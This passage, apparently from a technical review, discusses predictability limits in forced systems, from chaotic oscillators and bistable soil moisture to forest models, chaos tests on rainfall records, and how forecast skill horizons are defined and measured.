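The forcing has cancelled out, as the rain did for the linear reservoir. But $3x^2-1$ is negative when the tip is within 0.58 of the midpoint, where the magnets pull the copies apart. A difference can grow at a rate of 0.86 per unit of time at the midpoint, while close to a magnet it shrinks at 0.15. Shaking at $\gamma = 0.5$ carries the strip through the middle often enough that the difference grows on average.

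Additive forcing of this kind therefore affects error growth only by changing which states the system passes through. In a linear reservoir, errors shrink at the same rate in every state, so no pattern of rainfall could make it chaotic. In the Duffing oscillator, the rate varies from state to state, and the sign of the largest conditional Lyapunov exponent depends on how the strip is shaken.

Friction alone does not guarantee that nearby starting states converge. It shrinks the area of any small patch of starting states at a rate of 0.3, so the oscillator's two conditional exponents always add up to −0.3. They could be −0.1 and −0.2, or 0.1 and −0.4. In the second case, the patch stretches into a thread as its area shrinks, so nearby states can move apart.

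If the forcing changes slowly, predictability can rise and fall with it. *Characterization of a periodically driven chaotic dynamical system* deals partly with drivers whose period is much longer than the time errors take to grow. The largest Lyapunov exponent is positive overall, but the average error growth rate can differ considerably depending on the driver's phase when the forecast starts. In such a system, the forecast horizon depends on the start date even if the driver is regular.

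Stronger forcing can also make a chaotic system more predictable. In *Predictability of forced Lorenz system*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2017) added either constant or quasi-periodic forcing (a mix of cycles that never exactly repeats) to Lorenz's 1963 equations. In both cases, the predictability limit rose with the strength of the forcing. Positive forcing generally gave a longer limit than negative forcing of the same size.

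A later Lorenz model behaves in the opposite way. Lorenz-96 consists of values $x_j$ around a ring, with a constant forcing $F$:

$$\frac{dx_j}{dt} = (x_{j+1}-x_{j-2})\,x_{j-1} - x_j + F$$

When $F$ is small, every value settles at $F$. In *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model* (2009), stronger forcing shortened both the error-growth time $1/\lambda$ and the time over which the values stay correlated. *A Koopman-based framework for forecasting the spatiotemporal evolution of chaotic dynamics* (2019) tested a forecasting method that learns from data. Doubling $F$ limited the method's forecast horizon to about eight error-growth times, and doubling it again made forecasting difficult.

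The difference probably comes from what the forcing does in each model. In Lorenz-96, it supplies the energy for the instability. In the 1963 equations, added forcing can keep the state on one side of the butterfly-shaped attractor for longer, away from the region where nearby states separate. Knowing that a system is strongly forced is not enough to tell whether it is predictable.

### Two stable states

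A single water store cannot behave like the Duffing oscillator. Of two copies under the same weather, the wetter one always stays wetter, and if the weather is periodic this rules out chaos. However, a store can have two stable states if wet soil brings more rain, for example because local evaporation supplies part of it. Rain then depends on storage, and it no longer cancels from the difference between two copies:

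$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P(S) - \frac{S}{k}, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx \left[P'(S) - \frac{1}{k}\right]D$$

Errors grow wherever an extra millimetre of soil water brings in more rain than it loses.

Suppose $k$ is 30 days, and rainfall is 2 mm a day when the soil holds less than 80 mm, 4 mm a day when it holds more than 100 mm, and rises linearly in between. Soil moisture then has stable levels at 60 and 120 mm and a threshold at 90 mm. Near the threshold, errors double about every 10 days. Two copies that start at 89 and 91 mm reach 80 and 100 mm after five weeks. They then settle at 60 and 120 mm, so the initial difference of 2 mm becomes a permanent difference of 60 mm.

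Near either stable level, errors shrink with the usual memory time of 30 days. Two copies started on the same side of the threshold would therefore converge, and a test using them would show no lasting effect of the soil's starting state. The saturated and dry starts in Cosgrove and colleagues' experiment were far enough apart to reveal two stable states in the land model itself. But both runs received the same prescribed weather, so there could be no feedback through rainfall.

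Irregular weather shortens such a memory. In the example, one 40 mm storm would move the soil from the dry state across the threshold. The starting state determines the outcome for years only if the two states differ by much more than ordinary storms and dry spells change the soil moisture.

Vegetation in dry regions may meet this condition more easily, and it needs no feedback on the rain. Plants shade the ground and help water soak in, so seedlings survive better where plants already grow. A minimal model for the fraction $V$ of ground that plants cover is

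$$\frac{dV}{dt} = r\,V\,(V-A)\,(1-V)$$

Cover dies out below the threshold $A$ and spreads above it. With $r = 1$ per year and $A = 0.3$, errors near the threshold double every 3.3 years. Two plots that get the same rain but start with 29% and 31% cover would have about 20% and 40% after 11 years. The first would eventually be bare and the second fully covered.

The National Research Council's 2002 workshop report warns that two-way links between parts of a hydrological system can amplify errors in the starting state. It adds that averages spanning a sharp change in behaviour are not necessarily easier to predict. In the soil example, the two outcomes average 90 mm, but the soil does not stay at that level.

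A more realistic climate model shows that a chaotic system can have the same problem. Vannitsem, Demaeyer and Ghil (2021), in *Extratropical low-frequency variability with ENSO forcing*, used 36 equations for the mid-latitude atmosphere and ocean. Three more equations simulated El Niño, which strengthened or weakened the mid-latitude westerly winds but was not affected by the mid-latitudes. For a wide range of forcing strengths, the same El Niño history allowed two separate attractors, each chaotic and with its own kind of slow variation.

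A forecaster who knew the tropical forcing exactly would still need to know which attractor the mid-latitudes were on. Both attractors were fairly robust when the El Niño cycle was periodic, but when it was chaotic, some disturbances in the mid-latitudes moved the system from one to the other. Vannitsem and colleagues conclude that averaging an ensemble may then fail to reveal the slow signal, because its members can be on different attractors. The model is far too simple to show that the real mid-latitudes have two attractors.

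### Forest biomass: long memory or growing error?

Ecologists have also found that the starting state can matter for decades even without a threshold. In *Determinants of predictability in multi-decadal forest community and carbon dynamics*, Raiho, Dietze and colleagues (2020) studied a 2.9-hectare plot at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts. Their model, LINKAGES, simulates the birth, growth and death of individual trees. They ran 89-member ensembles from 1960 to 2010 and compared the results with biomass estimates from tree rings.

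One set of runs began from the model's own equilibrium after a spin-up, and the other from the spin-up corrected with the tree-ring data for 1960. The researchers then added one source of uncertainty after another. The table gives the average variance of the biomass forecasts, in (kg of carbon per square metre)².

| Uncertainty included | Start from spin-up | Start from 1960 data |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state and chance births and deaths | 0.1 | 1.5 |
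| Parameters added | 141 | 20 |
| Weather added | 310 | 30 |
| Process error added | 326 | 71 |

The paper's abstract attributes 49.1% of the uncertainty to process error, 32.5% to weather and 18.3% to parameters, but its discussion calls the initial state the dominant source. The percentages add up to nearly 100 without the initial state because the experiment could not separate its effect from that of chance births and deaths. Raiho and colleagues instead judged its influence by comparing the two sets of runs.

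That influence faded with time, so the main cause was long memory rather than error growth. The effect of the starting data on the variance decayed at 0.08 per year, a half-life of 8.7 years (the paper gives 4.25 years, which does not match its own rate). At that rate, the error in biomass itself has a memory time of about 25 years. After 50 years, the forecasts started from the spin-up still had 12% more variance than those started from the data.

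The initial state also changes how the forest responds to other influences. Uncertain weather added 169 to the variance in the spin-up runs but only 10 in the others. In the one-step error equation, the sensitivity $b$ to the forcing therefore depends on the state. The interaction between the initial state and chance births and deaths increased slightly over time, because different mixtures of trees developed differently. This could be a weak form of the threshold behaviour described above, but a single plot is not enough to establish that.

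Starting the model from a spin-up probably exaggerates the value of the data. A spin-up assumes a forest in equilibrium, but this one began growing around 1900 and lost many trees in a hurricane in 1938. A forecaster with even a rough tree survey would start much closer to the forest's actual state. The model also has serious faults. Its soil carbon rose to levels found nowhere on Earth, and the researchers could not rule out errors in their version of the code.

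### Skill that returns in summer

Soil moisture can restore skill that a weather forecast has lost. Guo, Dirmeyer and DelSole (2011), in *Land surface impacts on subseasonal and seasonal predictability*, found that realistic starting values for the land made the summer atmosphere more predictable for two to three months. Air temperature and precipitation became more predictable with lead time from spring to summer. *Rebound in Atmospheric Predictability and the Role of the Land Surface*, a 2012 follow-up on North America, found this effect in two-month forecasts starting as early as 1 May.

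Soil moisture anomalies can last for months, but in early spring the soil is usually too wet for them to change evaporation, so they barely affect the air. By summer, less water evaporates from drier soil, so more of the sun's energy heats the air. Guo and colleagues could explain where the land improved forecasts most by combining how long the anomalies last with how strongly they affect evaporation.

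The formula for a response to imperfectly known forcing reproduces the return of skill. The soil is now the slow driver, and the correlation between its predicted and true anomaly falls as $e^{-t/k}$. If $s(t)$ is the size of the soil's effect on the air relative to weather noise, the air forecast has a correlation of

$$R(t) = e^{-t/k}\,\frac{s(t)}{\sqrt{1+s(t)^2}}$$

If $s$ is 0.2 in late May, a forecast issued on 1 May with a soil memory time of 100 days has a correlation of 0.15 on day 25. If $s$ has risen to 1 by early July, the correlation on day 65 is 0.37, even though the soil forecast is less accurate by then. In autumn $s$ falls again and the skill disappears.

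This seems to conflict with a general rule, also stated in the 2012 paper, that the total predictability of a chaotic system cannot increase over time. The rule follows from comparing a forecast distribution with the climatological one. If the same model moves both forward by a day, they cannot become easier to tell apart, because any test that would distinguish them tomorrow can be applied today by running the model forward first.

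The rule covers the whole system but not its parts. With relative entropy $\mathcal{R}$, the measure that Branstator and Teng used for the ocean, the total divides into

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{soil}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{air given soil}}$$

Neither term can be negative. Information about the air alone, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{air}}$, cannot exceed the total, but it can start near zero and rise. In spring, the information in a forecast for the coming weeks is mostly about the soil. By summer the air depends on the soil, so some of that information is also about the air.

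Guo and colleagues call this a "transfer" of predictability, but the soil need not lose what the air gains, because dry soil and hot air can both carry the same information. The rule also requires every component to be included. If only the land and air are counted, total predictability could rise as the effects of an El Niño arrive from the ocean.

The size of the effect depends on the model. *Model Estimates of Land-Driven Predictability in a Changing Climate from CCSM4* (2013) found that land contributed less predictability in CCSM4 than in other climate models, though the pattern in space and time was much the same. The study measured how well the model predicted its own year-to-year variations, so real forecasts could gain less.

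A skill horizon is also harder to define when skill returns after being lost. Wesselkamp and colleagues set it at the first time the error reaches the tolerated level, so a May forecast would reach its horizon before its skill returns in summer.

Two-way coupling changes what it means for soil to lose the influence of its initial state. The top-right entry in the error matrix for air and soil, which represents the soil's effect on the air, is no longer zero, so the Lyapunov exponents no longer split into one set for the air and another for the soil. If two model runs start with even slightly different soil moisture, the difference reaches the air and grows there. After a few weeks the runs have unrelated daily weather and different rain, so their soils cannot converge exactly. Their statistics can still converge, as the seasonal averages did in Shukla's experiments with a fixed ocean.

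### Is there chaos in rainfall and river records?

In the late 1980s some hydrologists proposed that rainfall might be low-dimensional chaos, meaning that a system with only a few variables could produce the irregular rainfall record. Others later proposed the same for river flow. If they were right, instability within a simple hydrological system could limit forecasts, and a forecaster might predict the next few steps from the record alone.

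Rodriguez-Iturbe, Febres De Power and colleagues (1989) introduced the idea in *Chaos in rainfall*. They found signs of a low-dimensional attractor in a single storm but none in 148 years of weekly rainfall from Genoa. Sharifi, Georgakakos and Rodriguez-Iturbe (1990) then reported low-dimensional attractors in three storms in Cambridge, Massachusetts, measured with a very sensitive rain gauge, in *Evidence of deterministic chaos in the pulse of storm rainfall*.

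Most of this evidence relies on the correlation dimension. An analyst turns a record $y$ into points with $m$ coordinates each, using values a time $\tau$ apart:

$$\left(y_n,\; y_{n-\tau},\; \dots,\; y_{n-(m-1)\tau}\right)$$

Let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than $\varepsilon$. If the points fill a line, halving $\varepsilon$ halves this share, and if they fill a surface, it falls to a quarter. The correlation dimension is the exponent in this relationship:

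$$D_2 = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{d\ln C(\varepsilon)}{d\ln\varepsilon}$$

The analyst repeats the calculation for larger and larger $m$. Random data usually fill whatever space is available, so $D_2$ keeps rising with $m$. For a deterministic system with a low-dimensional attractor, $D_2$ levels off.

Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes*, showed that rainfall and river data can make $D_2$ level off, or look small, for other reasons:

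- **Zeros.** If 60% of days are dry, 36% of all pairs of days have identical rainfall. For $m = 1$, $C$ cannot fall below 0.36 however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, so the true $D_2$ is exactly zero. The same happens at any $m$. An analyst who ignores the smallest distances can still read off a small positive value. Daily rain from Vakari in western Greece gave less than 1.5 even at $m = 8$.
- **Skewed data.** Many small values and a few very large ones also lower $D_2$. For one such distribution, independent random numbers have a dimension of only $0.25\,m$.
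- **Autocorrelation.** In a slowly changing record, the closest points are often neighbours in time, strung along the path of the record like beads on a thread. The dimension then looks close to 1. Leaving out pairs that are close in time reduces the problem.
- **Short records.** One of the more lenient rules requires $10^{2+0.4m}$ values, which is 10,000 for $m = 5$ and a million for $m = 10$. A daily record would need 27 years for the first and over 2,700 years for the second.

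Koutsoyiannis generated 10,000 random values that were both skewed and autocorrelated, and their estimated dimension appeared to level off near 1. Storage in a linear reservoir under random rain is also autocorrelated, with a day-to-day correlation of 0.97 when the memory time is 30 days. Ordinary storage can therefore look like low-dimensional chaos.

Sivakumar, Persson and colleagues had defended the method for short records in *Is correlation dimension a reliable indicator of low-dimensional chaos* (2002). They studied 576 monthly values of runoff from the Araguari River in northern Brazil. They found how many past values gave the best predictions, then separately estimated the correlation dimension. The two results agreed reasonably well, and noise seemed to make the estimated dimension slightly too high. They argued that a record has to be long enough to represent the changes in the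 system, however many values it contains.

Their cross-check is better than using the correlation dimension alone, but it does not establish chaos. By the lenient rule above, 576 values are too few even for $m = 2$. Successful prediction isn't proof either, because any record with memory is partly predictable from its own past. Koutsoyiannis describes a test on the Nile in which a forecasting method from chaos theory worked equally well on real monthly flows and on artificial flows from a random model.

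Koutsoyiannis also offered an argument that doesn't depend on estimating a dimension. Athens once had 130 days without rain. If the last few rainfall values determined the next one, a row of zeros would always produce another zero, and it would never rain again. With values spaced 10 days apart, avoiding this contradiction requires at least 13 coordinates and an attractor dimension of at least 6. Koutsoyiannis argues that no finite number of coordinates is enough in continuous time.

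A rain gauge reads zero in many different states of the atmosphere, so the system cannot be reconstructed from rainfall alone. This does not prove that the system has many dimensions. If an instrument recorded the Duffing strip's position only when the strip was on the right, and zero otherwise, its record would also contain runs of zeros, yet the system has just three variables: position, speed and the phase of the shaking.

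Koutsoyiannis's evidence against chaos is stronger for humidity than for river flow. Hourly relative humidity in Athens has no zeros and little skew, and its 18,888 values gave reliable estimates up to $m = 4$. The dimension equalled $m$ each time, with no sign of levelling off. For daily flow in Greece's Pinios River, only the estimate for $m = 1$ was reliable. At larger $m$ the dimension seemed to keep rising, which is weak evidence against chaos. *Aggregation and sampling in deterministic chaos* (Salas, Kim and colleagues, 2005) also found conflicting results in the literature and examined whether adding up or sampling a chaotic series changes whether it is diagnosed as chaotic.

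The case for low-dimensional chaos in these records is therefore weak, but the atmosphere can still be chaotic. The simplified atmosphere with 102 positive Lyapunov exponents is deterministic, yet rain from such a system could easily look random in these tests. *A random walk on water* (Koutsoyiannis, 2010) rejects the sharp division between deterministic and random processes. Koutsoyiannis uses "stochastic" for systems, such as dice, that have too many dimensions for a purely deterministic description to be useful.

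Even a reliable positive Lyapunov exponent estimated from a river record could result from chaos in the weather. A better test of the river's own stability is to run two copies of a river model from different starting states under the same rain and see whether they converge.

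## How to define and measure a skill horizon for a forced process

If two copies of a river model converge under the same rain, an error in the starting state will not ruin the forecast. That test does not show how many days ahead the forecast stays useful.

For a chaotic system, the Lyapunov exponent nearly gives that number, through the same logarithmic formula used for atmospheric errors. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) applies the formula to ecological forecasts, with the largest acceptable error in place of the saturation level, and treats the horizon as infinite if the exponent is negative. An infinite horizon is correct for a perfect soil model with perfectly known weather, but real soil forecasts have errors in both the model and the weather inputs, and the formula includes neither. The horizon for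 a forced process therefore has to be calculated from measured forecast errors.

### Relative, absolute and potential limits

Petchey and colleagues introduced the forecast horizon to ecology as the distance at which the average quality of forecasts falls below a threshold of usefulness. The definition works with any measure of quality, and the distance can be in space as well as time. When they used one North American bird community to predict the make-up of another, the correlation stayed above 0.7 for communities up to about 600 kilometres apart.

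Wesselkamp and colleagues turned the idea into a formal recipe. A forecaster needs data to check the forecast against, a score, and a tolerance for error. If $S(t)$ is the error score at lead time $t$ and $\varrho$ is the tolerance, the horizon (they call it the forecast limit) is

$$h = \min\{\,t : S(t) \ge \varrho\,\}$$

They distinguish three versions:

- The relative limit uses observations as the check and the error of a reference forecast as the tolerance. With the CRPS as the score, it is the first lead time at which $1 - \mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{forecast}}/\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{reference}}$ falls to zero.
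- The absolute limit is the first lead time at which the error exceeds a fixed amount, such as 1.5 °C for soil temperature.
- The potential limit uses one of the model's own simulations in place of the observations, and the model's long-run distribution in place of climatology.

(The equations in the paper select the lead time with the lowest skill, which could come long after the first crossing. The text describes the first crossing.)

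Wesselkamp and colleagues treat the potential limit as an upper bound on predictability and the relative limit as a lower bound, and add that both depend on the model. The upper bound can even be too low. If a soil model drains too fast, its initial water content stops affecting the forecast too early, so its potential limit will be shorter than the limit a better model could reach in practice.

An absolute limit depends on its tolerance, so the tolerance needs a good reason. The same paper uses 1.5 °C for soil temperature in one experiment, but elsewhere gives 3 °C as the error above which simulated exchanges between land and air become unstable. A forest example shows how much this choice can matter. The group used iLand, a model that simulates individual trees, to forecast the height of the largest trees in 269 stands near Freiburg, starting at age 45. The tolerance was the gap to the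 next yield class, a forester's grade for how fast a stand grows. With this tolerance, the average limit for Douglas fir was zero years. When the tolerance was two classes, the forecasts for three of the five species stayed within it for the whole 65-year run. Most of the heights used to check the forecasts came from yield tables, so these figures are weak evidence about iLand itself.

### How Buizza and Leutbecher measured 16 to 23 days

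Buizza and Leutbecher measured the best-known relative limit for the atmosphere. They used 107 ECMWF forecasts, two a week from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 members and a length of 32 days. From every member they subtracted the average error of 500 past forecasts for the same time of year. They compared the forecasts with a reference ensemble of 100 sequences of real weather from the same weeks of the previous 20 years. They defined the forecast skill horizon as the lead time at which the forecast's average CRPS stops being significantly lower than the reference's, at the 99% level.

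The table gives some of their results in days, for regions outside the tropics (beyond 20° latitude) and within them.

| Variable | North | South | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa surface, single moment | 21–22 | 19 | – |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, single moment | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| West–east wind at 850 hPa, single moment | 17 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 8-day average | over 28 | 25 | over 28 |
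| West–east wind at 850 hPa, 8-day average | 23 | 20 | 26 |

Their main result is a skill horizon of 16 to 23 days for single moments at individual grid points. Some variables fall outside this range, such as temperature at 200 hPa in the north, which had a horizon of 28 days.

Each extra day of averaging extended the horizon by about half a day on average. Buizza and Leutbecher measured lead time to the middle of the averaging window, so an 8-day average centred on day 20 includes day 16, which is easier to predict. They found that this did not explain the whole gain, because forecasts of the window average had more skill than forecasts of the single moments inside the window had on average.

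Bias correction mattered even more in some cases. Without it, the horizon for tropical temperature at 850 hPa fell from 22 days to 12.5, and the horizon for 8-day averages fell from over 28 days to 6.5. Averaging shortened the horizon of the uncorrected forecasts because it reduces random errors but not a constant offset, which then makes up more of the total error.

The choice of reference can nearly double a skill horizon. Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of 17 days for single forecasts of 500 hPa height in the Northern Hemisphere, but their reference for this test was a randomly chosen past state, whose mean squared error is twice that of the climatological mean. A single forecast normally becomes worse than the climatological mean well before day 17. According to ECMWF's current user guide, the anomaly correlation of its single control forecast drops to 0.6 at around day 8 or 9.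 Soon after that, the forecast becomes worse than the climatological mean.

### How the threshold decides the answer

For a forecast with realistic variability, the squared error equals climatology's at a correlation $R$ of 0.5, the point where the NSE is zero. At the customary threshold of 0.6, the forecast is still 20% better. Below 0.5 it is worse, unless the forecaster damps it by multiplying each forecast anomaly by $R$. If the observed anomalies have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error is then

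$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2(1-R^2)$$

which approaches climatology's error from below and never exceeds it. The average of a large, well-calibrated ensemble behaves in the same way. Such a forecast has no natural horizon, because its skill is positive at every lead time. It needs a stated margin, for example "at least 5% better than climatology".

For the forced store with perfect rain forecasts up to day $T$ and a memory time $k$, a margin $m$ in squared error gives a horizon of

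$$t = T + \frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{1}{m}$$

The table applies this to $T = 10$ days. The CRPS column assumes normal distributions, for which the improvement is $1-\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

| Lowest accepted correlation | Margin in squared error | Margin in CRPS | Horizon, $k$ = 2 days | Horizon, $k$ = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 20% | 11 days | 25 days |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 11 days | 31 days |
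| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 12 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 15 days | 79 days |

The same forecasts of the slow store have a horizon of 25 or 79 days, depending on the threshold, but the threshold hardly changes the horizon for the fast store. A 5% margin is also stricter for CRPS than for squared error, since a 5% improvement in CRPS corresponds to nearly 10% in squared error.

The horizon of a weather forecast also depends on the threshold. In a 2017 seminar, Buizza and Leutbecher showed four horizons for the same forecasts of the 500 hPa height, at 25, 50, 71 and 97.5% of the saturated CRPS. They fitted the error growth with the same form of equation as Zhang, Sun and colleagues, but their constant term represents model faults instead of error from small scales. For recent northern winters, they gave a growth rate of 0.37 per day, a constant term of 1.3 and a starting error of 0.55. If the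 saturation level is about 55 in the same units, the error reaches the four thresholds at roughly 4, 7, 9 and 16 days.

A significance test also sets an implicit threshold, which falls as the number of cases grows because the test can detect a smaller advantage over climatology. Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of 18.5 days for the northern 500 hPa height with 28 of the 107 cases from their year, and 21 or 22 days with all of them. The effect can be much larger for a slow store. For a well-damped forecast, the smallest detectable correlation is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of independent cases. Four times as many cases therefore halve it, which adds $k\ln 2$ to the horizon without making the forecasts any better. For a memory time $k$ of 30 days, the increase is 21 days.

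Buizza and Leutbecher acknowledge that their definition counts even very small skill, which few users could exploit. They also mention two ways in which a horizon could become far too long:

- An ensemble with more members gets a slightly better CRPS, by a factor of $1+1/M$ for $M$ members. If a forecaster compares 1,000 members with a 100-member climatology, the forecast stays about 0.9% ahead forever, even when it contains no information. A formula that corrects for ensemble size removes this advantage.
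- A climatology based on the past 20 years is, on average, about ten years old. In a warming climate, a forecast can beat it indefinitely by being warmer. In tests on past years, this can be avoided with a climatology centred on the forecast year that leaves out the year itself.

The right threshold depends on how the forecast will be used, so no calculation can settle it. Petchey and colleagues accept arbitrary thresholds for basic research, and their examples include correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 and an $R^2$ of 0.6. For applied work, they want users to specify the variables and thresholds before anyone runs a model. This also prevents a forecaster from choosing the threshold after seeing which one gives the longest horizon.

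### Soil forecasts at French stations

Wesselkamp and colleagues measured relative limits for aiLand, the neural network that imitates ECMWF's land-surface model ecLand. They started it from measurements at French soil stations on 1 February 2022 and ran 1,000 members in six-hour steps, all with the same ERA5 weather. The members' starting values differed by random errors of about 5%. As a rough measure of model uncertainty, the researchers also switched off a random 18% of the network's internal units during the runs. The reference was a normal distribution fitted to each station's measurements from 2008 to 2022.

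The spread between members stayed small and tended to shrink at long lead times. The starting errors faded, as they should in a forced system, but the forecasts did not stay accurate. The researchers then repeated the runs from many start times over about nine weeks at one station, Condom-en-Armagnac, and averaged the skill at each lead time:

| Model layer | Limit for soil temperature | Limit for soil moisture |
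|---|---|---|
| 0–5 cm | 6 hours | about 3 days |
| 5–20 cm | not reached in 13 days | about 20 days |
| 20–70 cm | about 11 days | about 4 days |

The soil moisture limit in the deepest layer was a fifth of that in the layer above. If memory set these limits, the deepest layer should have the longest one, since deep soil changes slowest. The likely cause of the short limit is model error, because the model's moisture in that layer did not follow the measurements at this station.

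Convergence increases the penalty for such an error, because the CRPS of the ensemble approaches its absolute error as the members come together. A normal climatology with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or $0.56\,\sigma$, so a converged forecast scores worse than climatology if its typical error is larger than about half a standard deviation. A constant offset can easily be that large when a model with 31-kilometre grid cells is used to forecast a single point in a field.

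The limit of 6 hours for surface temperature is one time step, the shortest value the test could give. Skill at the surface varied strongly from day to day and stayed around zero, with hardly any trend over lead time. In such a case, the first time skill falls below zero is a poor measure of the limit. Suppose the true skill is 0.05 at every step and each estimate has a random error of 0.05. Each estimate then has a 16% chance of falling below zero. Over eight independent steps, or two days, the chance of at least one crossing is 75%, so a forecast with constant positive skill would usually appear to reach its limit within that time.

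An additional experiment came closer to measuring memory. It compared a combination of three emulators that started from station measurements with ecLand, which did not use them. Both received the same weather. The emulators' advantage in soil temperature lasted 12 hours at the surface, nearly two days in the middle layer and four days in the deepest. These limits increase with depth, as memory times do, and indicate how long the starting measurements were useful rather than how long the forecast was.

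### Skill by start date and lead time

Wesselkamp, Chantry and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in land surface forecasting*, covered a full year of start dates, which can show how a horizon changes with the seasons in a way that nine weeks at one station cannot. They trained three kinds of emulator to reproduce ecLand's soil moisture, soil temperature and snow cover: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a simpler feed-forward network and a set of decision trees. Emulators suit this work because the maps require a very large number of runs, and the feed-forward network simulated a year over Europe in about 3 seconds, compared with four hours for ecLand.

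For one region in northern Europe and one in the south, they started forecasts throughout 2021 and ran them for up to about a year. They plotted the anomaly correlation with the start date along one axis and the lead time along the other. Different causes of failure make different patterns on such a map:

- A horizontal band means that skill ends at the same lead time whatever the date. This is the pattern to expect when steady error growth sets the limit.
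- A vertical stripe means that forecasts from one start date fail at all lead times. The decision trees had this problem with starts in May.
- A diagonal stripe means that forecasts for one target date fail, however early or late they started.

In the northern region, failures clustered around changes in snow cover. For forecasts started on 1 January, the correlation fell below 0.1 by early May with the feed-forward network and in mid-May with the LSTM. Snow there melts abruptly in May, and all the emulators repeatedly got the date wrong. The LSTM still predicted snow in some places after the melt, while the feed-forward network predicted negative snow cover in others. All three also forecast poorly from late summer to autumn unless the forecast started in summer. Wesselkamp and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictable start of snowfall.

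That explanation is doubtful, because the emulators received ERA5 weather data for the whole forecast period and did not have to predict the weather. They were scored against an ecLand simulation driven by the same data, so a perfect emulator would have got the first snow right. In this experiment, the diagonal stripes that the researchers interpret as physical limits of predictability more likely mark dates when ecLand is hard to imitate. Snow cover changes abruptly at those times, so a small error in temperature can determine whether the ground is snow-covered or bare.

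This study also used a very lenient threshold. It defined the horizon as the time when the correlation reached zero or fell below 0.1, although the paper equates a correlation of 0.5 with an error similar to climatology's. A forecast with realistic variance and a correlation of 0.3 would still be within its horizon, even though its squared error is 40% larger than climatology's.

Because both land studies used reanalysed weather, their horizons reflect model error and the season. An operational forecast would have to use predicted weather, so it would usually lose skill sooner. The emulator study also left out ecLand's errors in describing real soil. The study's maps cover start dates in a single year, so a failure in May 2021 may not be typical of May.

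### Why one average horizon can mislead

Suppose a model forecasts snow-fed soil moisture every day from 1 January to 30 April. It has a skill of 0.6, except that every forecast for 1 to 20 May has a skill of −0.5 because the model gets the melt wrong. At any lead time from 20 to 120 days, those bad dates affect 20 of the 120 forecasts. The average skill is therefore

$$\frac{100\times 0.6 + 20\times(-0.5)}{120} \approx 0.42$$

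at all of these lead times. The average never reaches zero, so the horizon appears to be more than 120 days. Yet anyone who needed a forecast for early May got one that was worse than climatology, even three weeks ahead.

Averages can also hide large differences between seasons. For the 500 hPa height in the southern hemisphere, Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of 19.5 days in December to February and 14 days in June to August. Each season had only 28 cases, so the difference is uncertain.

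The order of averaging also matters. Wesselkamp and colleagues simulated an animal population that fluctuated around the number its environment could support, and made forecasts from many start times. For the same model, the limit was 22 generations when they averaged the skill before finding the crossing, and 16 generations, with a standard deviation of 12, when they found each forecast's limit and then averaged the limits. A forecast from the first start time reached its limit after 9 generations.

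Skill can also return after a gap, as it does when spring soil moisture begins to affect summer temperatures. A horizon set at the first crossing then misses the later useful period, while one set at the last crossing hides the useless weeks in between. Petchey and colleagues call such gaps forecast "blind-spots". They also point out that a single horizon cannot distinguish a forecast that is excellent until it suddenly fails from one that starts mediocre and declines slowly.

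### A procedure for forced processes

The steps below extend Wesselkamp and colleagues' method with tests that separate the effects of the weather, the starting state and the model.

1. Name the variable, the place and the averaging period. "Soil moisture" is too vague, while "weekly mean moisture in the top metre at this station" is enough. Say whether the lead time runs to the start, middle or end of the week, and whether the check uses measurements, a reanalysis or another model run.

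2. Score climatology and persistence on the same dates as the forecast. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on forecast verification, lists both among the usual unskilled references, along with random chance. For a slow store, persistence is the harder one to beat at short lead times. With a memory time of 30 days, a no-change forecast has a smaller squared error than climatology for 21 days. Damped persistence, which shrinks today's anomaly towards zero at the store's normal rate, is better still. For the store in the table above, a 5% margin in squared error gives a horizon of 55 days against climatology but 45 days against damped persistence.

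3. Run the model from the same starting states with three kinds of forcing: observed weather, forecast weather and weather from randomly chosen past years. The run with forecast weather gives the horizon a user would experience. If skill ends early even with observed weather, the cause is the model, the starting state or the weather observations, and better weather forecasts will not fix it. The difference between forecast weather and past years shows how much the weather forecast adds.

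4. Perturb the initial state in separate runs, with identical weather and no other source of randomness. In the aiLand ensemble, the starting errors and the switched-off units acted together, so the spread could not show how fast the starting errors alone faded. Use perturbations as large as real measurement errors, and add a few extreme pairs, such as saturated and dry soil, in case the system has two stable states. (A reverse ensemble answers a different question, namely how much it helps to know the starting state at all.)

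5. Report skill by start date and lead time before averaging anything. Include several years, so that a failure that happens every May can be told apart from one bad May. If the map shows mostly horizontal bands, a single average horizon is a fair summary. If it shows diagonal stripes, give the dates that the model fails to predict.

6. Choose the threshold before looking at the results, and state it together with the score, the number of cases and the size of both ensembles. List every crossing with its uncertainty, including the lead times at which skill returns. For an invented snow-fed river, the entry for 1 March might read: "Weekly mean flow, forecast weather, 25 years of starts. CRPS at least 5% better than both climatology and damped persistence on days 1 to 16 and 45 to 70."
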